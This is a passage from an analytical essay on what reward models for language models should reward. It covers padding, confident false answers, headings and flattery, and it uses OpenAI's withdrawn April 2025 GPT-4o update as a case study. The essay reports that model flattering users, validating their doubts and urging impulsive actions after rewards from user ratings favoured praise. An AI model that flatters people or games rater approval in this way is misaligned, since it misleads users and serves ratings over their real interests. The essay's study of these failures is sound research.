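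Style is easier to study than race in one respect, because an experimenter can assign headings at random. Even so, some causal paths cannot be separated. Suppose headings hold a reader's attention, and attention both helps the reader find facts and makes the answer seem more reliable. To keep the first effect and remove the second, we would have to set attention to its level with headings for finding facts and, at the same time, to its level without headings for judging reliability. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), by Nabi and the same colleagues, calls this obstacle a "recanting witness". When it is present, the effect along the chosen path cannot be recovered from the observed data.

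A cruder option is to block a path in advance. Pearl gives the example of forbidding employers to ask about applicants' gender, which stops direct discrimination if they have no other way to find out. Similarly, a developer could show raters every answer as plain text. This would prevent formatting from misleading raters, but it would also remove any help that formatting gives them.

The parallel with fairness also has a moral limit. People can have a claim not to be judged by their race, so even a small effect along a forbidden path may wrong someone. Nobody has a comparable claim not to have a response judged by its formatting, so a developer can reasonably tolerate a little unwanted influence of style if removing it would do more harm by also removing useful content.

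### Five examples

For each of the four targets, the table shows how a reward model should treat padding, a confident false answer, headings that help a reader find a fact, detail the user requested, and flattery (praise or agreement that the facts do not warrant). The last column is based on the assumption that the standard must keep measuring usefulness for the task.

| | Actual choice | Informed choice | Usefulness for the task | Validity under training |
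| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | Follow the raters | Reward only if raters still like it when they know it adds nothing | Ignore, or penalize for wasted time | Do not reward |
| Confidence in a false answer | Reward if it wins votes | Do not reward | Penalize | Do not reward |
| Headings that help find a fact | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward the help, not the headings |
| Detail the user requested | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward if it meets the request |
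| Flattery | Reward if it wins votes | Reward only if users want it knowing what it is | Usually penalize | Do not reward |

All four targets treat requested detail in almost the same way, as content that the request makes part of the task. None of them therefore supports penalizing every extra word regardless of what the user asked for. Useful headings also deserve credit under all four, but under the fourth a developer should reward how quickly readers find a fact rather than the headings themselves, because a bonus for headings would spread them to two-sentence answers.

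The targets differ on padding, but less than the invented worlds suggest. In world B, a reward model that follows raters' choices rewards padding, but the real raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly rejected lengthened answers. Removing a length bonus may therefore correct the reward model without going against raters' preferences.

The confident false answer produces the sharpest conflict. Raters tend to miss errors in assertive text, so they can prefer a false answer that they would reject if they noticed the error. But tone helps readers when it matches the model's reliability, so ignoring it is not quite the right remedy. Under the second and third targets, the score should depend on that match, which is impossible if tone can never change the score.

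### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Flattery is the hardest of the five because people may still want it after learning what it is. It is also the one for which a developer has published an account of a failure. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

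The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. The episode therefore does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

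Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test at that stage tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

If the target is what people choose, the trial supported the release. A defender of that target can reply that a few days of ratings do not represent what users would choose over months. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, makes a similar argument. It says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

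That promise also involves a value judgment. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment. One analyst may trust the advance choice because temptation is further away, while another may trust the later one because the person can then feel what is at stake. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot show which analyst is right. Someone who enjoys praise today and resents it next month has also made two conflicting choices, so a developer who counts only the second needs a further reason for doing so.

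OpenAI had one, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The failure was partly one of measurement, but it also fits the fourth target. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are informative. But once training rewards a thumbs-up, praise may be an easy way to get one. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

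Experiments confirm that many people like flattery. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6%, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

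Existing preference labels show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections and finds that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Penalizing all agreement would therefore lower a model's reward for correctly telling users that they are right.

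Some people change their minds about flattery when they learn of it, and others do not. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who lost motivation and doubted their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Other users viewed the behaviour favourably, and some connected it to principles of psychotherapy. The evidence comes from users' own posts, so it does not show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that an informed-choice target would remove some flattery and keep some support.

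### Who may decide

Paid annotators see the answers but usually follow the developer's guidelines when rating them. Users have the best claim to decide matters of taste because, unlike annotators, they live with the results. OpenAI's first account partly accepts this. It says no single default can suit 500 million weekly users, and promises more settings and a choice of default personalities.

Users who cannot see an error are less well placed to decide which influences a reward model should ignore, and users cannot consent to harm on behalf of others. If flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, for example, the other person in the quarrel also has a stake in the reward model.

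In practice the developer decides which influences to ignore, because it picks the raters, writes their instructions and weights the rewards. OpenAI says that interpreting users' feedback correctly is ultimately its own responsibility. But developers gain when users come back, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* warns that users' liking for sycophancy may give developers a reason to supply it. Letting a language model list the attributes that count, as Crome does, only moves the decision to whoever chose that model and wrote its prompt. Consulting experts and the public, as Nabi and colleagues advise, is a partial safeguard, and OpenAI says it is exploring democratic input on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

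Any of these arrangements could be called paternalistic, since somebody will overrule what raters chose. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose work Infante and colleagues criticise, argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. Their example is a cafeteria in which the order of the food affects what customers take, so the director cannot avoid influencing them. Every chatbot answer likewise has some format, so a developer must pick a default. But this does not show that the developer should base that choice on its own idea of what is good for users.

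Infante and colleagues usefully distinguish overriding what someone wants from helping an adult avoid what that adult would consider a mistake. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is overriding a preference, because the child really does want the chocolate and will enjoy it. A developer who stops rewarding confident falsehoods is helping users get the accurate answers they wanted. A developer who trains away headings that users enjoy, because the developer thinks plain prose is better for them, is closer to the parent. The charge of paternalism is also weaker when a reward model ignores a feature than when it penalizes it, particularly if users can still ask for the feature.

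Bernheim and Rangel reserve paternalism for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia. Even then, they would rely on the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. Expert raters could likewise stand in for lay users who cannot judge a medical answer, but only on the points where expertise matters. This excludes the taste for jargon that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe.

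### Asking raters again

A developer can test some of these judgments by asking raters to choose between two answers, pointing out the errors in both, and asking again. If raters no longer choose the confident false answer, their first choice depended on a false belief. To test padding, the developer can tell raters that both versions make the same claims. To test flattery, it can show them that the model gave equal praise to a deliberately bad draft.

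The second choice takes priority because the developer has checked the error, not just because it comes second. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between one's own choices is another choice, made under its own conditions, and that appealing to ever higher levels of choice has no natural end. A note saying "experts prefer the shorter answer" would not give the second choice priority.

Notes can also sway people by themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer was and then saw arguments written by a language model. Arguments against an answer lowered the average rating in 69% of cases on one dataset and 33% on another. The model generated arguments both for and against each answer, so a changed rating was not evidence of a better one.

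The test therefore needs a control group that gets equally long notes about harmless details. Suppose 70% of raters first choose the confident false answer, and 25% choose it after reading a note about the error. If the share in the control group falls from 70% to 60%, then about 35 points of the 45-point drop are due to the error, and the other 10 are due to receiving any note. It would also help to use new raters for the second question, since people may stick to an earlier choice to seem consistent.

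To find ancillary conditions that affect votes, a developer can have the same people judge similar pairs when rested and when tired, or with and without a time limit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that such changes within one rater deserve study alongside the better-known differences between raters. A preference for lists that appears only under time pressure reflects the rating conditions, though hurried users may have the same preference for good reason. Bernheim and Rangel's requirement that a person never choose the other option is too strict for noisy votes, so the developer would have to look for preferences that favor the same option on average across conditions.

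To judge usefulness, the developer can measure what people achieve. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a study in which participants receive feedback on their writing from assistants that vary in sycophancy. The researchers examine the revisions and the quality of the final text, as well as what users think of the assistant. The same design would work for headings if researchers measured how long people take to find a fact.

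The fourth target requires repeating these tests on answers from a language model trained against the reward. If headings helped readers find facts before training but not after, the developer should stop rewarding them, even if raters approved of them in the original data.
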